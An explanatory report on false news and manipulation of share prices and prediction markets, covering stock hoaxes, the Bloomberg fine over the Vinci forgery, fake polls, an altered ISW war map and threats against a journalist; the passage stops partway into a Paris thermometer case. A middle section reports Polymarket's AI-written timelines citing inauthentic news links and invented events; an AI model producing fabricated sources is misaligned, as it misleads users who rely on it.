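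Anyone who bought shares on the false tariff report and held them for two days would have made a good profit. Someone who bought an event contract on the same report might have lost money, because a pause on 9 April does not satisfy a contract with a deadline of 8 April.

### How the moves began and ended

False text can be public for some time before it affects a price. The Emulex release had been out for 43 minutes when the news service ran its headline. Craig sent his first tweet about Audience at 11:44 a.m. and his eighth at 1:09 p.m., but the shares did not start to fall sharply until about 2:19 p.m. The SEC did not identify what set off the selling. But Sarepta's shares began to fall about three minutes after Craig's first tweet about that company.

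In July 2013 Craig used the false Muddy Waters account again, to claim that US authorities were going to investigate Intuitive Surgical, a maker of surgical robots. The share price did not react. This may be because the real Muddy Waters had exposed his earlier tweets as a hoax, or because Intuitive Surgical was a much larger company than Audience.

The Pentagon dip ended before any official denial. Sarepta's shares also regained 80% of their loss within about five minutes of starting to fall, although the company did not issue a statement until about 5:30 p.m. Other recoveries depended more clearly on a correction. Nasdaq stopped trading in Emulex at 10:29 a.m. because the company had told it that the release was false. An automatic safeguard halted trading in Audience at 2:22 p.m., the real Muddy Waters disowned the tweets at 2:30, and the price was nearly back to normal by 2:38.

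A trading halt helps most when the truth comes out before trading resumes, which did not happen when shares in Vinci, a large French company, were falling. Its exchange, Euronext, automatically paused trading in the largest French shares when a price moved 10% from a reference level. According to the AMF, France's financial markets regulator, the mechanism worked as designed and stopped trading twice on the way down, but the shares fell more than 18%. It stopped trading a third time as the price rose after the company's denial. The AMF then asked Euronext to consider a lower threshold and a minimum length for each pause, so that investors would have time to assess the news.

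### The fine on Bloomberg

The Vinci case also led to the largest financial penalty in the table, which the news agency Bloomberg had to pay. At 16:05 on 22 November 2016, Bloomberg's "speed desk" in Paris, which turns company announcements into instant headlines, received an email that appeared to come from Vinci and reported serious accounting irregularities, a net loss where there had been profits and the dismissal of the finance director. Two journalists began publishing headlines from it at 16:06:04. Bloomberg deleted them between 16:14 and 16:16 and issued corrections, according to the AMF's *Décision de la Commission des sanctions du 11 décembre 2019* (2019). Vinci did not publish its official denial until 17:02.

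The AMF fined Bloomberg €5 million for spreading information it should have known was false. The regulator reasoned that the journalists had checked nothing, even though the release contained several errors and the news was bad enough to make the price collapse immediately during trading hours. An appeal court cut the fine to €3 million in 2021, ruling that the regulator should have considered how quickly Bloomberg corrected the mistake, according to Bloomberg News' *Bloomberg Fined $3.5 Million in French Appeal Over Hoax Release* (2021).

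Bloomberg appealed again. It argued that the European rules on market abuse let regulators punish journalists only for profiting from a false report or intending to mislead the market, and that it had done neither. It also warned that large fines would deter reporting, and said that France has no official code of journalism by which to judge its conduct. Five press organisations intervened on its side. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2021) pointed out that the AMF had pursued only Bloomberg, while the forgers had never been prosecuted or even identified.

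France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, rejected the appeal in February 2024. In *Freedom of the press and the protection of financial markets* (2024), the court held that false reports published in good faith must be assessed against the standards of journalism, which Bloomberg had not met. It considered the €3 million fine proportionate, given the losses to investors and a legal maximum of €100 million. Bloomberg had not disclosed its turnover or argued that the fine threatened its journalism.

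The press groups had a fair complaint, since Bloomberg was a victim of the hoax. But Bloomberg was in a good position to prevent the harm, because a call to Vinci's known press office would probably have exposed the fake release, and would have delayed a genuine story by only a few minutes. The fine gives news agencies a reason to make that call, but it does little to deter forgers, who have so far faced no penalty.

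### Small companies and slow promotions

The false reports about single companies caused falls of 9% to 59%, while the Dow fell about 1% after the White House tweet and the S&P 500 fell 0.3% after the Pentagon rumour. One reason is that an accounting scandal can destroy much of a company's value, whereas one explosion would do limited damage to the profits of hundreds of companies. The tariff rumour moved the index much further because tariffs affected most of the companies in it and investors found the rumour believable.

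Thin trading may have made Audience an easier target. On the day before Craig's tweets, about 77,900 of its shares changed hands, worth less than $1 million at the price before the hoax. That is closer to the trading in a modest event contract than in a stock index. But larger companies' shares also fell sharply. Emulex was worth about $3.7 billion before its price collapsed, and Vinci was one of the 40 companies in France's main share index.

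Small stocks did not always take longer to recover, either. Sarepta's price mostly recovered within minutes, while Vinci's was still down at the close. How easily someone can refute the claim seems to matter more. A company can say at once whether its chief executive has resigned, but it is much harder to disprove an article arguing that a small drug company has a brilliant future.

Shimon Kogan, Tobias Moskowitz and Marina Niessner studied articles of this second kind in *Social Media and Financial News Manipulation*, published in the Review of Finance. Promoters had paid writers to publish favourable articles about companies on investment websites such as Seeking Alpha, without disclosing the payments. One writer who had been offered such work investigated the business undercover and passed evidence to the SEC, which announced charges in 2017. The researchers therefore had a set of articles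 they knew to be fraudulent, and compared trading and prices around them with those around genuine articles. They also used a measure of linguistic authenticity to look for probable fakes in a much larger collection.

The fraudulent articles increased trading by ordinary investors and raised prices, with the clearest effects in small companies. After the SEC exposed the scheme, investors traded less in response to all articles on these sites, including legitimate ones. For small companies, the volume of such trading fell by roughly a quarter. This drop is less certain evidence of the scheme's effects than the initial rise, because other things could have reduced trading at the same time, though the researchers tried to rule them out. The known fakes are also an unusual sample, since they came from a scheme that was exposed.

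### Would AI have made a difference?

None of the hoaxers in the table needed AI. Internet Wire's distribution service made Jakob's email look like company news, and Bloomberg's terminals did the same for the Vinci forgery. The Associated Press and SEC hackers posted from the organizations' real accounts, so a better picture or more fluent text would have added little. They needed access to those accounts, which an image generator would not have given them.

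However, these cases are a biased guide to the future, because they are the hoaxes that worked well enough to become famous. Nearly all of them also date from before good AI generators were widely available, so they show that a hoax can move a price without AI, but not how much AI would help.

False news will probably contain fewer writing mistakes now that language models can easily remove them. The AMF counted the errors in the Vinci release among the reasons Bloomberg's journalists should have been suspicious. Craig misspelled "report" in his first tweet about Audience, and the name of Sarepta's drug in his tweets the next day. Clean prose, like a picture without visible faults, is now weaker evidence that a message is genuine. But the errors did not stop any of these hoaxes from working, which suggests that few people were using them to judge whether the news was real.

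Synthetic voices could do more harm if they defeated the checks people make on a suspicious release. A journalist who calls the number printed on a forged document may reach the forger, and a cloned voice would make the forger more convincing. But the trick fails if the journalist calls a number the newsroom already had.

The strongest argument that language models could have a large effect concerns paid stock promotion. Promoters of small stocks needed many persuasive articles under different names, and had to pay people to write them. Language models can produce such articles for very little money, about companies that few journalists or analysts follow closely enough to correct false claims. A sudden hoax needs only a sentence or two, so cheaper writing saves the hoaxer almost nothing.

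## How does a false report move an event-contract price, and how long does the move last?

Suppose a contract on whether one country will strike another this week trades at 8 cents when an unfamiliar account on X reports explosions. Traders can't check the claim yet, but they can estimate how often such reports are true. They can then convert that estimate into a price with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

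At 8 cents, the odds of a strike are 8 to 92. Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by a likelihood ratio, the chance of seeing such a report if there has been a strike divided by the chance of seeing one if there hasn't. If the report is ten times as likely when the strike is real, the odds become 80 to 92. That is a probability of 80/172, so the price should rise to about 46.5 cents.

A ratio of ten might mean that such reports follow 90% of real strikes and appear in 9% of weeks without a strike. If hoaxes become common enough that the reports appear in 45% of those weeks, the ratio falls to two, and the same report should lift the price to only about 15 cents.

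Traders can't at first tell true reports from false ones, so they discount both. When an honest witness posts about a real strike, the contract again rises only to 15 cents and stays there until better evidence arrives. Frequent fakes make the next fake less profitable, but they also slow the price's response to real events.

Several weak reports can add up to strong evidence if they are independent. Three independent reports, each with a likelihood ratio of two, have a combined ratio of eight, which should lift the price to 41 cents. But if the second and third accounts only copied the first, the three posts are no stronger evidence than one, and the right price is still 15 cents. Traders who mistake the copies for confirmation overpay by 26 cents.

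The same arithmetic can be used to estimate how long a rise should last. Suppose a second source confirms 90% of real strikes within an hour and never confirms a hoax. An hour without confirmation is then ten times as likely after a hoax as after a real strike, which cancels a report with a ratio of ten and returns the price to 8 cents. In a town with few working phones, a second source might confirm only half of real strikes that quickly. An hour without confirmation would then halve the odds, leaving the price at about 30 cents. A false report about such a place can therefore keep the price up for longer, even if every trader reasons perfectly.

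### Selling at the higher price

Suppose a manipulator buys 20,000 Yes contracts before posting a false report. The first ones cost 8 cents, but the order uses up the cheapest offers, so the average price is 9 cents and the total is $1,800. If the report lifts the price to 25 cents and the manipulator sells all the contracts at that price, they receive $5,000 and gain $3,200 before other costs. They would gain much more if the market falsely resolved to Yes, because each contract would then pay $1.

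The manipulator makes even $3,200 only if someone buys all 20,000 contracts at 25 cents. The quoted price may apply to only a few thousand, and each sale pushes it down. If the manipulator sells 5,000 contracts at 25 cents, 5,000 at 18 and the last 10,000 at 10, the gain shrinks to $1,350. Prices can also jump with hardly any trading, because sellers cancel their old offers when they see alarming news. In that case, a chart would show a large rise even though the manipulator had found few buyers.

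The manipulator could then bet on the correction, as Mark Jakob did with Emulex shares. With Yes at 25 cents, No costs 75 cents, and it will be worth 92 cents when Yes returns to 8 cents. Buying 20,000 No contracts would earn another $3,400 but would tie up $15,000.

In a deeper market, these orders would move the price less, and the false report would have to persuade traders with much more money to have the same effect. Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, built a simulated market and derived an approximate rule for its price, which settles at the average of the traders' valuations, weighted by their budgets. Under this rule, the price in the example would be 25 cents only if traders with about 44% of the money believed the report and valued the contract at 46.5 cents, while the rest still valued it at 8 cents.

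Ibrahim and Zaki provide a rough measure of depth on Polymarket. In the median market where they could detect an effect, about $21,773 of net buying accompanied a five-point rise in price. The median was $6,800 for culture contracts and $110,183 for sports contracts. In the example above, $1,800 of buying moved the price by about two cents, so the contract was somewhat thinner than the typical culture contract. Hoaxes on contracts like that are easy to set up, but the manipulator will struggle to sell enough to make much money.

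### Who repeats a false report

Some of the first traders to react may be bots. Ibrahim and Zaki cite research that attributes much of the activity on large venues to bots and professional traders. A bot that buys on alarming headlines will speed up the price rise, while one that looks for mispriced contracts will speed up the correction. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, describe bots that look for mispricing on Manifold, a prediction market with thousands of small contracts. There is little evidence about which kind of bot affects prices more in the minutes after a false report.

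Prediction-market companies also have ties to accounts that spread news. The Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, identified at least eleven X accounts that described themselves as sources of news or updates and claimed or displayed a link to Polymarket. CJR's *Polymarket Affiliates Are Spreading Misinformation on X* (2026) reports that their posts together received more than three times as many impressions (appearances on users' screens) as those of Polymarket's own account. One of them, @NewsWire_US, averaged over 200 million impressions a month. Its misleading post that President Trump was considering eliminating NASA drew more than 20 million.

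Other accounts labelled individual posts about Polymarket's odds as paid partnerships. They included ZeroHedge, which had shared the fake Pentagon photo in 2023. Kalshi has paid partnerships with news accounts too, but it gave up its affiliate badges in February 2026. A spokesperson said the company did not want to be associated with "something that might move a market".

These accounts could spread a false report to traders very quickly, and a link to a prediction market might make the report look better informed. But it is unclear how many of the accounts Polymarket pays, or for what. CJR also noted that the false claims were not necessarily connected to any wager, so the findings show careless reporting to a very large audience, but not manipulation.

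Axios' *Prediction markets have a fake news problem* (2026) describes false and misleading claims that also reached millions of people from the platforms' own social media accounts. *Kalshi Asks Influencers to Take Down Sponsored Conspiracy Posts* (Pearl, 2026) reports that in June Kalshi asked influencers to delete sponsored posts about the Los Angeles mayoral primary. Early counts in California often favour Republicans and then shift as officials count more ballots, and some of the posts had treated this shift as a conspiracy. Similar posts sponsored by Polymarket seemed to stay up.

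### AI-written timelines and quoted odds

Polymarket publishes AI-written timelines beside many of its largest contracts. Each entry describes a news event and its effect on the price. The Tow Center collected every timeline from markets with at least $1 million at stake, a total of more than 65,000 entries from 152 markets. CJR's *Polymarket’s AI is Feeding Users Fabricated Information* (2026) reports that the entries contained 353 links to Associated Press stories that the agency said were not authentic. One entry reported that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez was running for president in 2028, but she had not announced a run and the link did not work.

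On 23 May 2026, the timeline for a contract on a US-Iran agreement had a more worrying entry stating that the Financial Times had reported a deal. There was no deal, and the newspaper had reported only that the two sides were "edging closer" to one. The entry linked to Pravda Trump, a website in a known pro-Russian influence network, which had exaggerated the newspaper's story. A trader who trusted the Financial Times would have given the entry a high likelihood ratio, when its actual source deserved a ratio close to one.

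The explanations could also make a distorted price last longer. These timelines showed real price movements but explained some of them with invented events. A trader who sees an unexplained jump might suspect one large order and trade against it, but an invented news story gives the trader a reason to leave the price alone. The Tow Center did not test whether any entry affected trading. According to a notice on the page, the summaries are experimental and play no part in resolution.

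Polymarket has also used synthetic media. Shortly before New York's mayoral election in November 2025, it ran an advertisement with an AI-generated Zohran Mamdani in tears and claimed in the headline that his odds had collapsed. According to The Intercept's *These Apps Let You Bet on Deportations and Famine*, his odds on Polymarket had not collapsed at the time. Whether the advertisement changed anyone's trades is unknown.

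News organisations can pass a distorted price on to people who never saw the false report. Kalshi has agreements with CNN and CNBC, and Polymarket has agreements with Yahoo Finance and Dow Jones, which publishes the Wall Street Journal. Ibrahim and Zaki found that news articles quoted a market's odds about 33% more often in the days after a price jump of at least five points than in that market's ordinary weeks. A real event can cause both the jump and the coverage, so this does not show that journalists were following the price. Only 1.4% of jumps were followed within a week by an article quoting the odds, and a market's existing prominence predicted coverage far better than the size of the jump did.

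The feared version of this process starts with a trade. Atlantic Council's *Weaponizing the odds* imagines a foreign government spending a six-figure sum to move a thin contract on the fall of a regime. Its network of accounts and friendly media would then cite the price as evidence that the regime was in trouble, perhaps alongside AI-generated footage. The sum is realistic, given Ibrahim and Zaki's estimates. Getting mainstream press coverage would be harder, since the mainstream press quoted odds after only about 0.55% of price jumps in the least prominent fifth of markets, compared with 6.93% in the most prominent fifth. But a government with its own media could reach its usual audience without the mainstream press.

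This kind of campaign is difficult to detect from timing alone. *Manufactured Odds* (2026), a report by Alethea, a company that sells monitoring of online narratives, counted about 1,500 posts falsely alleging that the food company Beyond Meat had filed for bankruptcy. A surge in these posts in late March 2026 coincided with a jump in the odds of bankruptcy on Polymarket. Beyond Meat's quarterly results came out at the same time and could easily have caused both, and Alethea rightly does not claim that the posts moved the odds.

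### What experiments have found

Most research on manipulating prediction markets tests trades made to move the price, without any false news. In an early experiment at racetracks, the economist Colin Camerer bet on randomly chosen horses and cancelled the bets about 12 minutes later. According to Rasooly and Rozzi's summary, the effect on the odds seemed to vanish within around 20 minutes. Racetrack bettors see similar races all the time and probably agree roughly on what a horse's odds should be, which makes an unusual price easy to recognise.

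In 2006, Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter tested manipulation in laboratory markets by giving each trader partial information about an asset's value and offering some traders a bonus for pushing its price up. The other traders expected this and adjusted the prices at which they would trade, so the market price remained about as accurate as before. But traders in a contract on a distant war have much less information than those in the laboratory, who knew that manipulators might be present and were given simple clues that determined the asset's value.

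Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf tested whether they could manipulate a real election market by making 15 trades in two related contracts on the 2000 US presidential election at the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic exchange. They also studied historical attempts at manipulation, including by politicians who bet on themselves to look more popular. They found little sign that anyone could distort the prices for long. But a few trades on one election can't reveal a small, lasting effect, because nobody knows where the price would have gone without them.

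Rasooly and Rozzi dealt with that problem by using many markets at once. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly divided 817 Manifold contracts into three groups. They bought Yes in one group until the price rose five points, bought No in another until it fell five points, and left the third alone. They then recorded prices every hour for 30 days and again after 60 days.

The trades created a ten-point gap between the average prices of the Yes and No groups. No real-world event justified the gap, but it was still about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days, and 5.6 after 60 days.

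The effects faded faster in some markets than in others, as this comparison after one week shows:

| Feature of the market | Share of the gap gone, with the feature | Share of the gap gone, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Same question on Metaculus, a forecasting site | 47% | 23% |
| Above-median trading in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% |
| Above-median number of traders | 33% | 17% |
| Above-median total trading volume | 31% | 19% |

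Only the difference for recent trading was significant at the 5% level, but all four are in the direction the researchers' theory predicts. Outside forecasts help because they give traders something to compare with the price. In the researchers' model, traders base their beliefs partly on the market price. Even if the price doesn't affect their beliefs at all, a simulated market of 11 traders with widely different opinions reverses only about 40% of a five-point shock. If traders fully adopt the price as their belief, the market reverses none of it.

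The markets were very small, with an average of 27 traders, and the researchers excluded any that would have cost more than about $2 to move by five points. Traders used a play currency that they could convert only into charitable donations, so correcting a price earned them almost nothing. A follow-up used 110 markets with a currency redeemable for dollars and moved each price by four points, at an average cost of $15.72. Prices again moved part of the way back, but the average Yes price remained higher than the average No price for the six days with data for every market. The effect therefore also occurred with real money, though this experiment was smaller and shorter.

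Smart and colleagues simulated a market with 100 ordinary traders and one "whale", a trader with a very large budget who always overvalued the contract. The whale needed about 40% of the market's money to cause a price error distinguishable from ordinary noise. According to their formula, the error equals the whale's share of the money times the amount it overvalues the contract, so a whale with 40% of the money who values a 50-cent contract at 60 cents raises the price by 4 cents.

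Under the formula, a whale of any size has some effect, so the 40% figure depends on how noisy the simulated market was. Few people could supply 40% of the money in a US presidential market, but many could in a contract with a few hundred small traders. The distortion lasted longer when the other traders were slow to change their minds, and strong herding could make the price swing back and forth before it settled.

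Ibrahim and Zaki studied real-money trading on a much larger venue, but they did not measure how long prices stayed at their new level after a jump. They also left out the last 48 hours before each contract resolved, when prices naturally move towards the result. That was sensible for their purpose, but it means the study provides little evidence about false reports posted shortly before a deadline.

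*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) also found evidence of manipulation for profit. It examined very short Polymarket contracts on the prices of assets such as bitcoin, and found that some traders bought or sold the asset itself near the end of a contract to change the outcome. Their trades moved the asset's actual price, so this manipulation didn't involve false news either.

None of these experiments shows exactly how long a false report would move an event contract's price. A manipulator who only trades must use their own money to move the price, and other people can profit by trading against them. A false report can persuade many other traders to move the price with their money, so it may have a much larger effect for the same cost. But people can publicly disprove a false report, which they can't do with an anonymous trade. That may be why small, plausible trades on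 Manifold still affected prices after 60 days, while the effects of most of the stock-market hoaxes described earlier wore off within minutes or hours.

### The fake polls of August 2026

The closest real test so far came in August 2026, when an unknown organisation called Median Strategies published three fake opinion polls, on the governor's races in Wisconsin and Nevada and the mayoral race in Los Angeles. The Los Angeles poll showed Mayor Karen Bass leading her challenger, Nithya Raman, by about 12 points. Bass's campaign shared it, and the California Post reported it as news.

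The forgery needed only some numbers and a website little more than a week old, not an AI-generated picture or voice. Basic checks kept it out of the polls collected by The New York Times and FiftyPlusOne, because Median Strategies had not supplied standard information about itself and did not answer their questions. FiftyPlusOne's head of research, Mary Radcliffe, acknowledged that a forger with plausible answers might have got through. A language model could help a forger write such answers, though there is no evidence that anyone used one here.

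Peoples, Thomson-Deveaux and Sweet (2026) checked the trading for the Associated Press in *What to know about the fake election poll numbers*. On Kalshi, a contract on Bass winning rose from about 63 to 65 cents within 15 minutes of the false post. On Polymarket, roughly 20 accounts bought thousands of contracts in her favour six minutes after the post. A typical trade in the race that week was worth less than $10, so the burst of buying was unusual even though the price hardly moved.

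Dayen, the executive editor of The American Prospect, followed the prices for longer. The Kalshi contract peaked at 67.2 cents and fell after the Los Angeles Times exposed the fake on 17 August. On Polymarket, the price of Bass's contract rose from 61 cents on the day before the poll's release to 70 cents early on 17 August. Some of that nine-cent rise may have come from several days of campaigning and other news. The price change in the first 15 minutes is better evidence of the poll's effect, but it excludes trades by people who saw the poll later through Bass's campaign or the California Post.

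The first buyers on Kalshi gave the poll little weight. Under Bayes' rule, a move from 63 to 65 cents corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.09, where a ratio of 1 means no evidence. Traders may have distrusted an unknown pollster, or thought that even a genuine poll in August would be weak evidence about November. Many may not have seen the poll yet.

The fake Wisconsin and Nevada polls caused no visible price movement, but this is weak evidence that traders recognised them as fakes. The Wisconsin poll put Francesca Hong 23 points ahead in the Democratic primary for governor, and traders already considered her the strong favourite, so the poll had little room to move the price. Grigera Naón (2026) reported that the markets and the genuine polls both misjudged the race, which Hong lost.

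The evidence does not justify Dayen's certainty that there was "literally no other motivation" for fake polls than to manipulate a prediction market. The Guardian identified the polls' creator as Rahil Prakash, aged 21, who described them as a social experiment and denied placing any related bets. According to *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets*, an NPR report carried by Michigan Public, Kalshi examined Prakash's account and found no trades on those races. Polymarket found no account in his name, but its search is less conclusive because the offshore venue lets people trade anonymously. Neither search could rule out trading by a friend.

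A manipulator could not have made much money from the poll. Buying 20,000 contracts at 61 cents and selling them at 70 would have earned $1,800 on paper. But the manipulator would have had to find buyers for $14,000 of contracts in a market where people typically traded a few dollars at a time.

### Kalshi's claims, and how to test them

Kalshi presented the episode as a success. Its spokesman, Jack Such, told NPR that prices had "barely reacted at all" and that election markets are "a filter for misinformation" because traders lose money if they act on bad information. Kalshi also pointed to its own study of the Los Angeles primary, in which a trader bet more than $1 million on the Republican candidate, Spencer Pratt. The company said the bet moved the odds for only nine seconds.

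Amanda Fischer of Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, told NPR that event-contract markets are "very easily manipulated" and that platforms mostly catch offenders afterwards, which is too late for an election. She thinks existing law prohibits election contracts.

The Associated Press's figures support Kalshi's claim that the first reaction to the Los Angeles poll was small. They do not show that the market filtered out misinformation, because a market that ignores every poll would look the same. To test whether it did, researchers would need to compare reactions to fake polls with reactions to genuine polls that had similar results and timing. They would also need a list of false reports compiled without looking at prices, so that it includes hoaxes that did not move them.

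Another test is whether Bass's price fell when the Los Angeles Times exposed the fake poll on 17 August. If the poll was still supporting the price, it should have dropped within minutes of publication, and the size of the drop would show how much of the distortion had lasted for four days. Otherwise, the story should have had no effect. This test requires trade data timed to the second from both platforms, and a check for other news about the race in the same minutes.

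Kalshi's nine-second figure is harder to judge without the underlying records. The company has an interest in the result, and it chose the example. A market that can absorb $1 million so quickly is also far deeper than the typical Polymarket contract in Ibrahim and Zaki's data, so the result may not apply to smaller markets. The Pratt buyer may also have offered other traders an obvious bargain, whereas a convincing false report would give them a reason to hold back.

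An independent check would need the buy and sell offers available before and after the Pratt trade, the highest price the trade reached, and coded account numbers showing who took the other side. If one professional firm made most of the trades that corrected the price, the recovery depended on that firm, which might not be trading a contract on a small town at three in the morning. Polymarket's trades are public, but full records of its past offers are not, according to Ibrahim and Zaki. Kalshi could release both its trades and its past offers for the Los Angeles contracts without naming any customer.

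## Have the sources that settle event contracts been corrupted?

In November 2025, someone added a false Russian advance to a map of the war in Ukraine that was used to settle event contracts. France's weather service suspects that someone also tampered with an airport thermometer in April 2026. Between those two cases, bettors threatened a war correspondent who refused to change a report. There is no evidence that an AI-generated image played a part in any of the three cases.

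### The crossing in Myrnohrad

The Myrnohrad contract would pay Yes holders if the Institute for the Study of War (ISW) showed any part of one crossing in red on its map by 11:59 pm Eastern Time on 15 November 2025. Russian forces were then on the outskirts of the town, and few observers expected them to take it that day. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout*, a handful of bettors stood to profit by as much as 33,000%. To make that much, they must have bought Yes at about 0.3 cents.

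Shortly before the contract resolved, the map showed Russia in control of the crossing. Polymarket paid the Yes holders, and by the next morning the map no longer showed the Russian advance. Ukraine was still fighting for the town when Responsible Statecraft published its report.

In a statement on 17 November, ISW (2025) called the edit "unauthorized and unapproved" and apologised to its readers. It said it had removed the edit before normal work began on 16 November, but did not mention betting. ISW also said that its staff adjust the map throughout the day and may reverse any change. They now post a note on the map during editing and another when the day's version is final. The contract had not distinguished between provisional and final versions, so shading that ISW considered provisional could decide it.

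Reports conflict about when the edit appeared. 404 Media put it just before 10:48 UTC on 15 November (5:48 a.m. in Washington), while ISW dated it to the night of 15–16 November, Eastern Time. 404 Media's source may have meant 10:48 p.m. Eastern Time, which would place the edit on the night ISW named, 71 minutes before the contract's deadline. 404 Media's date could also be a day early, but an edit at 5:48 a.m. on 16 November would have come almost six hours too late for the contract. Nobody has confirmed either explanation. ISW's date is probably more reliable, because ISW runs the map and the date fits Responsible Statecraft's account of a payout that night and a correction by morning.

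The amount of money involved is also uncertain. Responsible Statecraft put the bets at $1.3 million, but Struct's trading records show $289,000 for the 15 November contract. The larger figure may include contracts on the same town with other deadlines. Neither figure measures the winners' profits. $100 would buy about 33,000 Yes contracts at 0.3 cents each, but only if other traders were willing to sell that many.

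The rules excluded temporary errors on the map, but this didn't help the No holders because Polymarket had already paid out when the edit disappeared, according to Responsible Statecraft. ISW has not said what time it removed the edit.

On 18 November, ISW removed the name of one of its geospatial researchers from its website and from the credits of its daily Ukraine maps. A source familiar with the incident indicated to Responsible Statecraft that ISW had fired the researcher. ISW did not confirm this or say whether it had investigated. The timing suggests that ISW held the researcher responsible, but nobody has publicly linked the researcher to a Polymarket account or to any of the winners. The case for a betting motive is circumstantial but strong, because the false advance covered the crossing named in the contract, appeared around the contract's deadline and then disappeared.

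Traders were also suspicious of a change on 29 October, when ISW's map showed that Russia had taken a railway in the city of Kupiansk just before a contract resolved. Two rival maps, DeepState and Liveuamap, did not show the advance. This is much weaker evidence, because honest mapmakers often disagree about a front line and ISW disowned only the Myrnohrad edit. Losing bettors are also quick to suspect fraud. "If I win, skill. If I lose, rigged" is a saying among Polymarket's users, according to Responsible Statecraft.

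### Mapmakers who never agreed to settle bets

ISW told 404 Media that it "strenuously objects" to the use of its maps for settling bets and does not consent to it. DeepState, whose map was the fallback in the Myrnohrad rules, made a similar complaint later that month.

Meduza's *Ukrainian war-tracking project DeepState accuses crypto prediction platform Polymarket* reports that Pentagon Pizza Watch had added DeepState's live map to Polyglobe, a tool that displays Polymarket contracts on a globe. When a user pointed at a contract, Polyglobe outlined the area that would decide it. DeepState said it had never authorised a bookmaking service to use its work. It suspected Pentagon Pizza Watch of copying the map automatically or using a free data feed intended for military and humanitarian users. Pentagon Pizza Watch apologised and removed the map.

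That settled the argument over Polyglobe, but a platform can still name a public map in a contract's rules without the mapmaker's help. In mid-November 2025, according to Meduza, Polymarket had nearly 100 active contracts on the war, with almost $100 million at stake. Mapmakers therefore have to protect their work from people with a large financial interest in changing it, a role they never asked for. Soldiers, officials and journalists use the same maps, so they are also at risk.

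### Threats against a war correspondent

On 10 March 2026, during a war between Israel and Iran, an Iranian missile exploded in woodland about 500 metres from homes in Beit Shemesh, near Jerusalem. Emanuel Fabian, the Times of Israel's military correspondent, reported that a missile had struck an open area and that nobody was hurt. He also posted a witness's dashcam video of the explosion.

Fabian did not know that a Polymarket contract depended on his wording. The contract would resolve to Yes if Iran carried out a drone, missile or air strike on Israeli soil that day. But intercepted missiles did not count, "regardless of whether they land on Israeli territory or cause damage". Yes should therefore win if the explosion came from an intact warhead, and No if it came from the remains of an intercepted missile.

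The Washington Post's *A journalist reported a missile strike. Then came the death threats* (2026) describes another rule, under which No would win if nobody could confirm a strike within 48 hours. A Discord user had noticed that the Israeli military's daily report did not mention a strike, which made Fabian's report and video especially important to the Yes side.

The first request for a correction arrived the same day, as Fabian recounted in *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill* (2026). A man who gave his name as Aviv wrote that the city and the ambulance service had corrected their reports, and that only an interceptor fragment had fallen. Fabian replied that, as far as he knew from the military, it was a warhead, and that a fragment would not normally cause such a large explosion.

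The next day someone called Daniel asked for the same change, then kept asking. Daniel warned that The Economist was already quoting Fabian's supposed mistake, but attached a screenshot from the Economic Times, an Indian news site. More questions arrived by email, Discord, WhatsApp and X. Some of these people may have sincerely believed that Israel had intercepted the missile, or may just have wanted to know whether it had.

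One email contained a screenshot of Fabian's exchange with Daniel in which someone had replaced Fabian's reply with a fake. In the fake reply, Fabian thanked Daniel, said that the military had confirmed an interception and promised a correction soon. The same image then appeared on X, where a user asked Fabian if a correction was coming.

The forgery could hardly have fooled Fabian, who knew what he had written. It might have persuaded traders to buy No because they expected a correction, or misled the UMA token holders who vote on disputed contracts. There is no sign that it did either, and replacing a few lines of text in a screenshot doesn't require AI.

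A journalist at another news outlet also approached Fabian on behalf of an acquaintance who wanted the report changed. When the journalist confronted him, the acquaintance admitted that he had bet on Polymarket and offered a share of his winnings if Fabian changed the report.

Fabian then received death threats. Just after midnight on Sunday 15 March, someone calling himself Haim gave him until 1 a.m. to change the report. Haim wrote that if the report cost his side $900,000, "we will invest no less than that to finish you". He also offered Fabian money. Later messages described Fabian's neighbourhood and family, and counted down the minutes he had left.

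A caller then posed as a lawyer named Vered, supposedly acting for a US company that wanted to investigate Fabian for manipulating the market. Fabian thought the voice sounded like a young man's. He hung up and contacted the police, who opened an investigation.

Fabian told the Washington Post that he had considered giving in, because the detail hardly mattered to anyone else. But he decided that people who could make money this way would come back with more demands, so he left the report unchanged.

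Polymarket condemned the threats and said prediction markets "depend on the integrity of independent reporting". It later announced on X that it had banned the accounts of everyone involved and would pass their information to the authorities. It did not answer Fabian's questions about whether it could help identify suspects, what it could do to prevent such threats or whether it knew of similar incidents.

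### $200,000 or $14 million?

Estimates of the money at stake in the missile contract differ widely, largely because most of it was bet after the explosion. The Washington Post's analysis of trading data found about $200,000 at stake at the end of 10 March and another $7 million in bets over the following days, which means about 97% of the money in that count came in after the event. AllMind AI's *How ‘Irrelevant’ Prediction Market Detail Led to Death Threats*, a machine-written summary of a news story, puts the share at more than 90%.

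Fabian reported that bettors had wagered more than $14 million. His figure may be a total of all trades, which would count a contract again each time someone resold it.

The late traders were in effect betting on how UMA's token holders would vote. The Washington Post found one account that would win $1.6 million and another that would win $1.3 million if the contract resolved to Yes. Two accounts stood to win about $400,000 each if it resolved to No. Haim is the only source for his $900,000 figure.

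The contract was still in dispute on 16 March. Fabian and the Washington Post published their accounts before the dispute ended, so neither gives the final resolution. Polyguana's *Will Iran strike Israel on March 10?* (2026), which tracks the contract's price, had Yes at 99.75% on 15 March. That price shows that traders expected Yes to win, but not what the token holders decided.

Israel's military did not settle what had exploded either. Fabian said the military had confirmed to him verbally that it was a warhead. When the Washington Post asked for more information, a military spokesperson had none but promised to look into it.

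### A thermometer at Charles de Gaulle airport

Polymarket offers contracts on the highest temperature in a city on a given day. It settled the Paris contracts using a weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport run by Météo-France, the national forecasting service. On the evenings of 6 and 15 April 2026, the station recorded sudden rises in temperature that changed which contracts won.

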